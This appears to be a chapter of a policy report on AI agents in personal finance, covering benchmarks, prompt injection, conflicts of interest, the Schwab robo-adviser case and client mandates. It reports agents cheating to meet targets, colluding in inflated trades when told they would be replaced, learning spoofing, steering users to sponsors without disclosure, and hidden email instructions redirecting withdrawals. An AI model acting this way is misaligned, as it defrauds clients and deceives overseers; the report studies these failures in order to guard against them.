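Some newer models are good at resisting pressure to cheat to meet a target, but others aren't. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) tested 12 models on realistic work tasks with performance targets that they could meet by cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 never cheated in 80 runs, whereas GPT-5.5 cheated in 21% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Only 4 of the 40 scenarios involved finance, so the ranking might differ for a trading agent.

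Newer versions aren't always safer. GPT-5.5 cheated more than GPT-5.1 (21% against 6%), and Grok's rate also rose. GPT-5.5 could usually recognise its cheating when asked. When Li and colleagues had it judge its own conduct, it identified 14 of its 17 offences as unethical.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in a situation closer to financial fraud. Six AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee trade. The models under test committed no misconduct when they were only trying to make a profit. The researchers then told two rival coffee roasters that their boards would replace them unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target.

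When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other coffee at hugely inflated prices in all three runs. In one, each bought 30 kilograms from the other at about 60 times the market price, so both recorded $30,000 of revenue but neither was better off. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival firm, it refused to take part, and no such trade happened in any of three runs.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. But each pairing was run only three times, and the original instructions had said that only revenue mattered. Closing a loophole worked less well than forbidding fraud. In a version with a profit target, Sugiura and colleagues changed the accounting rules so that inflated trades were no longer profitable. The two GPT-6 Astra agents mostly stopped making those trades, but traded with each other at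 the highest price the new rules accepted.

An agent can commit misconduct without being threatened, or even being able to read a threat. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader that learned by trial and error with profit as its only goal. It discovered spoofing, the illegal practice of moving a price by placing orders the trader doesn't intend to complete.

### Hostile input

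Suppose a financial adviser uses an agent to read clients' emails, update their records and arrange withdrawals. An email arrives that seems to come from the saver with £200,000. Most of it is about her annual review, but it also contains an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, for the agent to send her withdrawals to a different bank account.

This is prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in text an AI agent reads. It can work because the model receives the adviser's instructions and the email as one stream of text and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts to obey. If the agent could only summarise emails, the adviser would get an odd summary, but because this agent can also change payment details, the saver could lose her money.

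Trading agents resist hidden commands fairly well, but false information often fools them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) found that planted commands succeeded in 14% of runs and planted information in 62%, rising to 79% for invented facts. This makes sense, since an agent that trades on a false report is reacting to news, as its owner wanted. A good score on tests of hidden commands therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to use for trading.

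*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that three models would sell an entire position because of one fake headline. The models also fell for real hoaxes, including the false press release that crashed the shares of the technology company Emulex in 2000, though that is a demanding test because it fooled human investors too. More worryingly, builders of real trading agents copy academic designs, and none of the 15 that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checked where a story came from and looked for confirmation elsewhere.

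Low attack rates can also be misleading. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under its default instructions in tests that included banking tasks. However, the model often put off financial actions when a request left out details, so the researchers told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. A firm tired of its agent's questions might do the same, which could remove some of the protection without the firm realising it. A safer way to make the agent useful is to restrict what it can do after it reads text from outside.

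### Where the fault starts and where the loss appears

The email attack begins with something the model reads and ends with a bank transfer. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *SoK*, their survey of 142 papers, technical standards and other documents on agents that trade and pay. Faults usually start in an agent's reasoning, its tools, its identity checks or its dealings with other agents. The harm then appears in custody (control of the assets), settlement (the final exchange of money and assets), the wider market, or compliance with the law.

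Faults are hard to catch because each part of the system can work correctly by its own standards. If an agent chooses the wrong trade, the bank still receives a valid instruction from an authorised system and carries it out. An agent might also choose the right trade but send it through a compromised tool that changes the amount. The client would lose money, and reviewing the agent's reasoning would not reveal the fault.

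Because agents have memory, a loss can come weeks after the fault that caused it. A false entry that an attacker gets into an agent's long-term memory can influence decisions long after the original message has gone. The agent that kept following a deleted strategy shows that this can happen without an attacker. The survey deals mainly with cryptocurrency and automated online payments, but the email case applies equally to an ordinary bank account. Mao and colleagues consider some of their 12 routes from fault to loss speculative.

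### Speed, irreversibility and repetition

An AI agent's financial mistakes can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. In the memecoin contest, the agents made about 100 decisions per account per day. A supervisor who spent one minute on each would need an hour and forty minutes a day for every client. In 2012, a fault in ordinary software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400m in under an hour.

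Many financial actions are also hard to reverse. Suppose the saver has £100,000 in a fund of company shares, and a fake headline cuts the fund's price by 8%. Her agent sells for £92,000, the company denies the story, and the price recovers within the hour. Buying back the same holding now costs £100,000, so she has lost £8,000. The buyer did nothing wrong and keeps the profit. A mistaken cryptocurrency payment can be even harder to reverse, because there may be no bank to try to recall it.

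Finally, an agent can repeat the same mistake in every account it runs. A human adviser who misremembers a tax rule harms only their own clients. An agent that makes the same mistake for 100,000 people could cost each of them £40 a year, or £4m in total, and few would notice losing £40. A repeated mistake is easier to put right, though, because once the firm finds the fault, it can search its records for everyone affected and repay them all. That would be much harder if a thousand advisers had each made a different mistake.

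## Whose interests will the agent serve?

A firm usually wants to fix an agent that misstates tax rules or relies on fake news, because such mistakes drive customers away. It has much less reason to fix an agent that favours expensive funds if the firm collects the fees. The duty of loyalty exists to deal with this kind of conflict, and it applies to firms that advise through software as well as to human advisers.

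### The duties of care and loyalty

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the main regulator of investment advisers in the United States. Its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The interpretation explicitly covers robo-advisers, and a firm can't escape the fiduciary duty by having its clients sign a waiver.

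The duty of care has three main parts. The adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, which means asking about her finances, experience and goals, and investigating an investment before recommending it. An adviser who chooses the broker must also seek best execution, which is the most favourable total cost or proceeds for the client in the circumstances. Finally, the adviser must monitor the client's investments as often as their arrangement calls for. These duties don't always require the adviser to recommend the cheapest product, because a fund's other features can outweigh its cost.

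Loyalty means the adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. Telling her that the firm "may" have a conflict is not enough if it already has one. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary client, the firm must eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained. Even if the client consents, the advice must still be in her best interest.

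| Duty | What software can do | What only the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the client | Ask questions and notice changes, such as retirement | Decide what the agent must know before it recommends anything |
| Advise in her best interest | Compare many products with her needs | Investigate the products and check that the agent's advice is reliable |
| Seek best execution | Compare costs on every trade | Choose the brokers and review them regularly |
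| Monitor her investments | Check the account continuously | Agree the scope of the service and step in when the agent fails |
| Be loyal | Rank products without using the firm's revenue | Turn down payments, disclose other conflicts and obtain consent |

Software could carry out much of the duty of care, and might monitor an account better than a busy human. The duty of loyalty is harder to automate, because conflicts of interest usually come from the firm's business arrangements. An agent can disclose a fund's payments to the firm only if it has information about them, and even then it can't refuse the money.

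### Designing AI to a fiduciary standard

Some scholars want developers to build fiduciary duties into AI systems from the start. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for this. The designer first studies the setting in which the system will work, then identifies the people it serves, and then assesses their best interests. After that, the designer makes the system loyal to those interests and appropriately careful. For the saver with £200,000, the second and third steps would establish that the agent serves her rather than the fund manager, and that she needs money that lasts through retirement rather than an enjoyable app.

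Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that the law should impose a duty of loyalty on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent, especially in areas such as finance. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 and that was still a discussion draft in August, would ban agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. As a weaker alternative, the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* suggests that policymakers make sure users know when an agent is working for a corporation.

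One objection is that loyalty needs an accountable person. A human adviser who cheats a client can lose his licence, savings and reputation. An agent has none of these, and no client can sue it. Calling the software a fiduciary could also help a firm blame it for the firm's own decisions. This is a good reason not to make the agent itself the fiduciary, but it doesn't count against the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues, which puts the duty on companies. A design procedure can help those companies meet that duty.

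It is less clear how much loyalty the law can demand from the developer of a general-purpose model, who may know nothing about the client or what a brokerage earns from her trades. A narrower duty might work better. For example, the developer could be required not to build in a preference for its own partners, and to tell firms about any known tendency of the model to favour sponsors.

Another objection is that AI models are too opaque for anyone to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if a company can't ensure its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This standard may be too strict for an assistant that explains what a bond is, and nobody can guarantee a human adviser's loyalty either. The argument is much more convincing for an agent that can move a client's life savings.

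### How the firm's interests can diverge from the client's

Commissions are the most familiar conflict of interest. If one fund pays the firm 1% of each investment and a similar fund pays nothing, the firm earns £1,200 by having its agent put £120,000 of the saver's money into the first. A firm that sells its own funds has the same incentive to steer savers toward them, even without outside payments. It may also limit the agent to its own products, and the agent could then honestly recommend the best fund available to it even if better ones are sold elsewhere.

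Paid placement is a newer conflict of interest for general-purpose assistants. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100m of annualised revenue from them within six weeks. Advertising gives the company a reason to let advertisers influence answers, though an advert beside an answer doesn't prove that they have.

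Some firms also earn more when clients trade more. Schwab's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, for example, disclose that the brokerage receives revenue from the trading venues where it sends clients' orders for exchange-traded funds. Suppose an agent replaces the saver's whole £200,000 portfolio four times a year, and each sale and each purchase costs her 0.1%. She would pay £1,600 a year, even if the new investments were no better than the old ones. An agent rewarded for engagement may also send frequent alerts, which keep clients looking at their accounts and tempt them to trade.

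Conflicts of interest are hardest to detect when a firm trains an agent to increase the firm's revenue. An auditor can read a commission contract or a written instruction to favour a sponsor. But if the firm rewards the model during training whenever a client buys a product that is profitable for the firm, the model may learn to favour those products without any such instruction. It could also learn tactics that nobody at the firm chose, as the simulated trader rewarded only for profit learned to spoof.

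### Experiments on steering

Language models often favour a sponsor when their instructions encourage it but don't require it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models such instructions about certain airlines and tested them as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

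The steering didn't depend on false statements. In a second test, customers asked for a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false claims about price, flight time or stopovers, but when the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus favoured sponsors less than most models did, but it still left out the disclosure about 98% of the time. A firm that checked its agent's answers only for factual errors would not have caught the steering or the undisclosed sponsorship.

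Telling a model to be loyal to the customer doesn't reliably work. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to serve only the customer, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, and often did so more than 90% of the time.

A more specific request worked far better. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the sponsored flight's share fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. Clients have to know to ask for the table, but a firm could build this step into its agent.

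Steering works on people too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an ebook from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
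|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually promoted, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Active persuasion made by far the biggest difference, and results were similar across the five AI models. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant.

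These people may not have lost much. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. A reader can enjoy a sponsored novel as much as any other, but an investor who picks the more expensive of two similar funds ends up with less money. The earlier experiment in which a chatbot promoted the worse of two virtual funds is closer to the investor's situation.

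*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a subtler method, in which an agent steers a customer by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a firm earns most from annuities, which pay an income for life. Its agent could ask a saver whether she fears running out of money but not whether she is seriously ill, even though illness could make an ordinary annuity a poor choice. The recommendation would follow from her answers, so an auditor would have to look for the question the agent left out.

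### The Schwab robo-adviser

The clearest real case involves a robo-adviser, software much simpler than today's agents. The brokerage Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Every portfolio held some cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out, keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

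Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. But the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own data showed the cash would cost clients money under most market conditions, without reducing their risk. Schwab didn't tell them this between March 2015 and November 2018. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

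In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $187m to the clients they had harmed, without admitting or denying the findings. A JD Supra summary of the SEC's order breaks this down into $45,907,541 of gains that Schwab had to give up, $5,629,320 of interest and a $135m penalty. The subsidiaries also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and advertising.

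Suppose a client has a $100,000 portfolio with 10% in cash. If her other investments earn five percentage points more than the cash, she misses out on $500 a year, or 0.5% of her portfolio, and her statement doesn't show this as a fee. If Schwab's bank earned two points more on loans than it paid her, it would make only $200. In a year when her other investments did worse than cash, holding cash would have helped her.

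The SEC's case was about misleading clients, so holding cash was not wrong in itself. Schwab defended the arrangement as a choice for investors who preferred it to paying an advisory fee, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge dismissed a class action by clients who argued that holding so much of their money in cash breached Schwab's fiduciary duty (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

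The software did what Schwab designed it to do, so testing it for malfunctions would not have revealed the conflict. The best evidence was in the firm's internal analyses, which clients couldn't see. Schwab has since disclosed more about the cash, and says in its FAQs that the interest rate now matches the yield on one of its money market funds, which invest in very safe short-term debt. That limits what Schwab can earn at the client's expense, but the client still earns less on the cash whenever shares do better.

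### The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have made disclosure insufficient for many conflicts like Schwab's. Brokers and investment advisers that used predictive technology when dealing with investors would have had to check each such system for conflicts. They would then have had to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, or neutralise its effect. For example, disclosure alone would not have allowed a firm to keep using software that set clients' cash levels to raise revenue.

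Trade associations objected that the proposed rule defined the technology so broadly that it could include a spreadsheet. They also argued that the rule would discourage useful tools, be expensive to follow, and abandon the long-standing approach of letting clients consent to conflicts after full disclosure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, without adopting a replacement.

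The complaint that the proposed rule was too broad was reasonable, since a retirement calculator doesn't need the same scrutiny as an agent that picks funds. The argument for relying on disclosure looks weaker after the ebook experiment, in which most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. Withdrawing the rule left the 2019 interpretation in place, so an adviser must still eliminate or reduce a conflict that it can't explain to an ordinary client. The rule would not have covered general-purpose assistants that aren't acting as advisers or brokers.

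### Comparing the remedies

Disclosing a conflict of interest costs little and leaves clients free to accept it in return for a lower fee. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only if a client has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and has an alternative. It protects clients even less when the agent is autonomous, because a client may read a warning once and never see the options the agent rejects over the following year.

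Banning certain payments removes the incentive itself. The UK has banned product providers from paying commission to advisers on new retail investment recommendations since the end of 2012. But a ban like this doesn't stop a firm from favouring its own funds, and clients have to pay for advice in some other way, which can put off people with small savings. A ban is most clearly justified where the payment doesn't benefit the client, such as a bonus for each trade.

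A firm can also withhold what it earns from each fund from the part of the system that ranks them. That part would still receive the funds' charges, risks and past returns. This is more reliable than giving the model the sponsor's name and asking it to ignore the name. The firm should hide brand names as well, or the model may recognise the firm's own products. But this safeguard fails if someone has already filled the menu with funds that are profitable for the firm, or set a minimum cash level that the ranking can't change.

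An auditor can check whether any of these measures work with paired tests, which give the agent the same client twice and change only what the firm earns from a fund. Suppose the agent recommends the fund to 300 of 1,000 test clients when the fund pays the firm nothing, and to 380 when it pays a commission. The commission has moved a net 80 clients into the fund. If each invests £50,000 and pays 0.8 percentage points more in annual charges, together they lose £32,000 a year.

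These tests can miss a bias that the agent learned during training. If it favours a fund by name, changing the commission may make no difference, so the auditor should also compare the agent's choices with the cheapest similar funds. Small technical details can distort the results too. In an early version of the study by Maier and colleagues, the AI model that graded the answers ran out of space before it gave a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. A firm with that bug might have concluded that its agent served clients' interests.

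For a regulated firm, the best combination is probably to ban payments tied to individual trades or products, keep other revenue data out of the ranking, and run paired tests after every model update. The firm can then disclose the conflicts that remain, such as a limited menu of products.

### Unequal treatment and vulnerable clients

An agent can also treat some clients worse than others. In the flight test, the models recommended the expensive option to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. This pattern could easily hurt the saver, because her £200,000 might make her seem rich even though it has to last the rest of her life.

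Poorer customers didn't always do better than richer ones. When customers asked for a cheaper airline, Llama 4 Maverick, prompted to reason step by step, suggested the sponsored airline to 53% of poorer customers and 31% of richer ones. In another test, where the customer couldn't afford either flight, Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended the more expensive one to poorer customers 93% of the time.

The most worrying results involve payday loans, small short-term loans at very high interest. Wu and colleagues told models to promote such lenders and then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. They counted recommendations by searching for lenders' names and similar phrases. This method can also count warnings against a loan, but a manual check suggested that it inflated the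 figures by less than 2%. A firm can keep products like payday loans off its agent's list altogether. A comparison table doesn't solve the problem, because the cheapest payday loan may still be harmful.

Agents may also learn enough about people to exploit them. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account could infer financial distress or cognitive decline that the person never mentioned. Even an agent trying to help its user can reveal too much about her. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Alavi and Nozari found that sellers could work out almost exactly how much a buyer would pay just by talking to her AI agent. The researchers conclude that better instructions can't prevent this, because the agent reveals her preferences by representing her. An insurer could use such a conversation to charge a customer more.

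In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones. Advice can still differ between customers when their needs differ. An agent should usually recommend fewer shares to someone who needs the money next year, but it has no good reason to recommend more shares to a client only because he says he is a man, as GPT-5.2 did. Auditors can also use paired tests here, changing one personal detail and checking whether the client's needs justify any difference in the advice.

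The agent needs a stricter rule for signs of vulnerability, because a firm could use the same information to protect a client or to sell to her. Suppose the saver mentions that her husband died last month. The agent could suggest that she wait before making any large decision, or offer to put her in touch with a person. It should not use her grief to choose a product or time a sale. An auditor could test this by running the same conversation with and without the bereavement and comparing what the agent tries to sell her.

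## How much authority should a client hand over?

A client who approves every trade keeps control but loses much of the benefit of an agent, because it can't trade while she is busy or on holiday. She can instead sign a mandate, which sets out the limits on what the agent may do for her and how its permission ends. The agent can then trade for months without asking her. How well the mandate protects her depends on its limits and whether she understood them.

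### Consent to limits instead of trades

British consumers already let other firms use their bank accounts through open banking, a system for sharing financial data and starting payments. It relies on a person clicking "approve". Mills notes that this consent has a defined scope, expires after a set time and can be revoked, but can't accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks.

He proposes that clients give agents "bounded, revocable consent". The client sets her preferences, risk limits and permissions in advance, and each firm checks them when the agent tries to act, without making her log in again. The firm would need to know whether the action falls within authority she gave and has not withdrawn, rather than whether she agreed to that particular trade.

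One signature probably cannot give informed consent to everything that follows. At the pace of the memecoin agents, one account would see about 36,500 decisions a year, and no client could foresee them all. Both the client's circumstances and the agent may also change. The brokerage eToro (2026) says in its risk disclosure that changes to an underlying AI model can affect how an agent behaves in a client's account without warning. Individually harmless decisions can also add up. If the saver with £200,000 allows transfers of up to £5,000 but sets no limit on the total, 40 transfers would empty her account.

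A discretionary manager's client also signs only once, but both her own limits and the manager's suitability duty protect her. eToro states that connecting an automated application creates no advisory or portfolio management relationship, and that no compensation scheme or ombudsman covers losses from an agent's trading. Its clients therefore depend much more on the limits they choose.

A client who can't predict 36,500 decisions can still give meaningful consent to limits if she understands the worst result those limits are likely to allow. For example, she can decide whether she could bear to lose £24,000.

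### The building blocks of agentic finance

A mandate is of little use if other firms can't check it. Mills lists six things that must be in place before agents can safely act for clients across several firms.

| Building block | What the saver's agent needs | The gap in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Her goals, current prices and product terms, and a record of results | Each provider holds part of her records, and there is no universal product list that software can read |
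| Identity | Proof of who she is and that the agent acts for her | There is no register of agent operators and no requirement to verify agents |
| Authorisation and delegation | Limits that a firm can check in real time | There is no standard way to delegate a range of financial actions |
| Payments | A way to pay using authority she gave in advance | The payment rules assume that a person approves |
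| Liability | A clear rule on who pays for a loss | Firms need clarity on how existing rules divide responsibility |
| Supervision and audit | A record of what it did, on whose authority and with what result | Firms need standards for the evidence they should keep |

A weakness in one of these can undermine the others. If the agent has the wrong information about the saver's goals, it may pursue the wrong aim even if it is highly competent. If a bank can't verify the agent's identity, it can't tell the agent from an impostor. If the bank doesn't know who would pay for a mistake, Mills expects it to ask the client to confirm every step, which would make the mandate pointless.

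Many brokerages connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside data and tools. Mills points out that MCP lacks strong identity guarantees, clear mandate structures and strong audit standards, because its designers meant it for general use. He recommends that the FCA develop standards for agents as part of its work on open finance, which would extend open banking to products such as savings and investments. The main drawback is that people may adopt agents before the standards are ready.

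### A sample mandate

Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, advises trading firms to start by defining what an agent is and isn't authorized to do. A mandate for the 58-year-old saver might read as follows.

1. The agent manages £80,000 in a separate account. It can't move the client's other £120,000.
2. It may hold cash, UK government bonds and the 15 diversified funds on the attached list. It may not buy individual shares, options or cryptocurrencies.
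3. It may not put more than £20,000 into any one fund, or more than £48,000 into share funds altogether.
4. Once the client has approved the first portfolio, the agent may trade up to £20,000 of investments per quarter without asking.
5. It may transfer up to £1,000 at a time and £2,000 a month, and only to the client's own current account. It can't add a payee.
6. It may not borrow, sell short or buy funds that use borrowing.
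7. It must ask before making any sale that would create a tax bill. It may not move a pension or change a beneficiary.
8. The mandate expires after 12 months and does not renew automatically.
9. The brokerage suspends the mandate if the client reports a bereavement, separation or serious illness, if she seems confused about the account, or if her sister, whom she has named as a trusted contact, raises a concern. Regular transfers to her current account continue.
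10. The client can revoke the mandate at any time in the brokerage's app or by phone, without going through the agent. The brokerage then blocks new orders, cancels unfilled ones unless they protect an existing holding, and sends her a list of anything still in progress.

With the limit on share funds, the saver would lose £24,000, or 12% of her savings, if those funds fell by half. Without it, the agent could put all £80,000 into share funds, and the same fall would cost her £40,000. The limit on payees also helps against the email attack described earlier, because a hijacked agent could send money only to her.

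Suspension is the hardest part to get right. A brokerage usually won't know about a divorce unless someone mentions it, and searching the client's emails for signs of one would be intrusive, so it seems better to rely on reports from her or her sister. If the agent notices possible confusion, such as several contradictory instructions in a week, an employee should call her before drawing any conclusion. A false alarm might offend her, but leaving a diversified portfolio alone for a fortnight would rarely lose her much money.

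An AI agent's mandate should probably end if the client loses mental capacity, unless someone with legal authority over the client's affairs renews it. In England and Wales, an ordinary power of attorney also ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, while a lasting power of attorney can continue.

The terms for revoking a mandate also need to cover open orders. Suppose the agent has ordered £10,000 of an exchange-traded bond fund, and the broker has bought £4,000 of it when the saver revokes the mandate. If the order stays open, the broker could spend another £6,000 after she has withdrawn her permission. This can happen at Interactive Brokers, whose *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* states that revoking an AI's access doesn't automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders.

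Cancelling every order can also cause harm. An order to sell an investment if it falls to a set price may limit her losses. And if the agent has just sold one fund to buy another, cancelling the purchase leaves her in cash. Her list of orders should therefore show each one's purpose and let her reverse the brokerage's default choice.

### Actions that need a person's approval

Mills expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks and to use stronger controls for actions that involve a lot of money or significantly affect the client. The five actions below, with illustrative costs, show why both size and reversibility matter.

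| Action | What is at stake | Can she undo it? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move £5,000 between two funds | About £10 in trading costs | Usually, for another £10 | The agent acts and reports |
| Sell a fund with a £15,000 taxable gain | £3,600 in tax at a rate of 24% | Only partly, as she may still owe the tax | She approves after seeing the estimated tax |
| Move a pension | Possibly a guaranteed income for life | Often not | She approves after talking to a qualified person |
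| Borrow £80,000 to double an £80,000 investment | A 25% fall costs £40,000 instead of £20,000 | She can repay the loan but can't undo the loss | Ban it by default |
| Change who inherits her pension | Possibly the whole pension | Yes, but only while she is alive and has mental capacity | She confirms directly with the provider |

A rule based only on the amount of money would miss a change of beneficiary, which moves no money when it is made. A mistake in that change could go unnoticed for years, and the saver might have died by then. A mandate should limit totals as well as single actions, because small permitted payments can add up to overspending, as they did in *EAIR*.

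There are good reasons to require a person's approval for some actions, however capable the agent is. The client may know something the agent doesn't, such as her plans to remarry. An approval request sent through the provider's own app also gives her a chance to stop a fraud that has fooled the agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators including the FCA, wants firms to set clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that people may struggle to follow an agent that compares products, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously. A compulsory pause would give them time to understand what the agent is doing.

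The main objection to fixed bans is that they deny help to people who have no adviser. Mills finds that demand for AI seems strongest for complex or high-stakes decisions, such as those about debt, pensions and investments. A cautious regulator would restrict these same decisions. People with low financial capability already find it harder to get help from firms. Only 45% of them agree they had suitable ways to contact a financial provider when they needed to, compared with 65% of all adults. Suppose a man has £60,000 in old pensions that charge 0.75 percentage points more than a good modern one. If the rules require an adviser's approval to switch and he can't afford an adviser, he will keep losing about £450 a year.

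This objection is strong against requiring a professional's approval for every pension transfer, but much weaker against requiring the client's own approval, since most people move a pension only a few times in their lives. The agent can still find the old pensions, compare the charges and fill in the forms. For a simple pension with no guarantees, the provider could then show the client what he would gain and lose, wait a few days and ask him to confirm. The provider should require a conversation with a qualified person only when the client might give up something valuable, and should pay for that conversation if he can't. A short list of compulsory approvals also makes people more likely to read each request.

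### What brokerages allow

Retail brokerages already offer parts of such a mandate. Robinhood launched agent trading in May 2026, initially for shares only (Robinhood, 2026). According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the client puts money into a separate account for the agent, and by default she must approve each trade. The agent can trade without approval if she has told it not to ask. Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit outside agents, and the client bears the losses.

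The separate account limits what the agent can trade, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the client's Robinhood accounts. A hijacked agent couldn't sell her other investments, but it might leak details of them. Robinhood's credit card for agents has tighter limits. The agent can see only the virtual card that the client has authorised, and Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that she must either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit.

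In June 2026, Interactive Brokers required clients to approve every order, as Chmiel reported in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (2026). By 22 October, it had announced a service that lets clients approve limits instead of each order the AI submits, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. Clients who use the standard connection must still approve every order.

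With Interactive Brokers' newer service, the client transfers cash into an "AI Partition", where the agent can trade shares and share options but can't borrow or sell short. The broker also slows down the agent's orders. These limits are closer to the sample mandate, though options can be very risky. The saver couldn't use the service because it isn't open to new UK customers.

Interactive Brokers also warns that clients who link browser-based agents give them full control of their accounts, "without any controls or limits". Such an agent may use the brokerage's website as the client would, so the limits she set for the official connection would not apply.

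eToro leaves more to the client. She sets an objective, an amount of money and operating rules, and the agent trades within them. eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation* describes giving the agent specific permissions that she can revoke. But eToro doesn't apply default risk limits to automated strategies, and has no automatic circuit breaker to stop an application that keeps opening positions by mistake. It advises clients to use only money they can afford to lose entirely. By that standard, the saver should give an agent very little of her £200,000.

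Other brokerages separate trading from moving money. Schwab's October 2026 pilot bars the connected model from moving clients' funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). NinjaTrader's *Safety & Disclosures* describes a similar restriction, but an agent with the right permissions can change an account's risk settings. This is a serious weakness if those settings are meant to restrain the agent, since the agent could loosen them to meet a target. Ordinary code that the agent can't change needs to enforce the mandate.

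### Payment tokens and spending limits

Card networks are building their own way for clients to delegate, using payment tokens that stand in for card numbers. In Visa's scheme, the client adds her card to an agent, and Visa issues a token for that agent. She then confirms her instruction with a passkey, a secure login that she might unlock with a fingerprint. When the agent buys something, it gives the shop payment credentials. Visa lets agent providers manage the tokens once they are issued, and offers tools to record consent, set spending limits and manage mandates. A token for one agent should be much easier to cancel than a card number that the client has given to many shops.

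Mastercard (2025) announced a similar scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It has since added Verifiable Intent, which links the client's identity, instructions and transaction result in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. If a client authorised £50 for running shoes and the agent spent £500 on a watch, the record should make the dispute quick to settle.

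The record would help less if she had asked for "a good bond fund". It could prove that she gave the instruction, but not that the fund was good or that she understood what she was authorising. These schemes also deal mainly with shopping, while most of the saver's risk is in her investments and pension. Mills adds that the payment and identity systems now in development don't work together, and that each platform has its own way to revoke permission. A client who uses several agents might have to revoke each one's permission separately.

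People seem cautious about delegating even ordinary purchases. Mastercard reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

### Clients who cannot judge the limits they set

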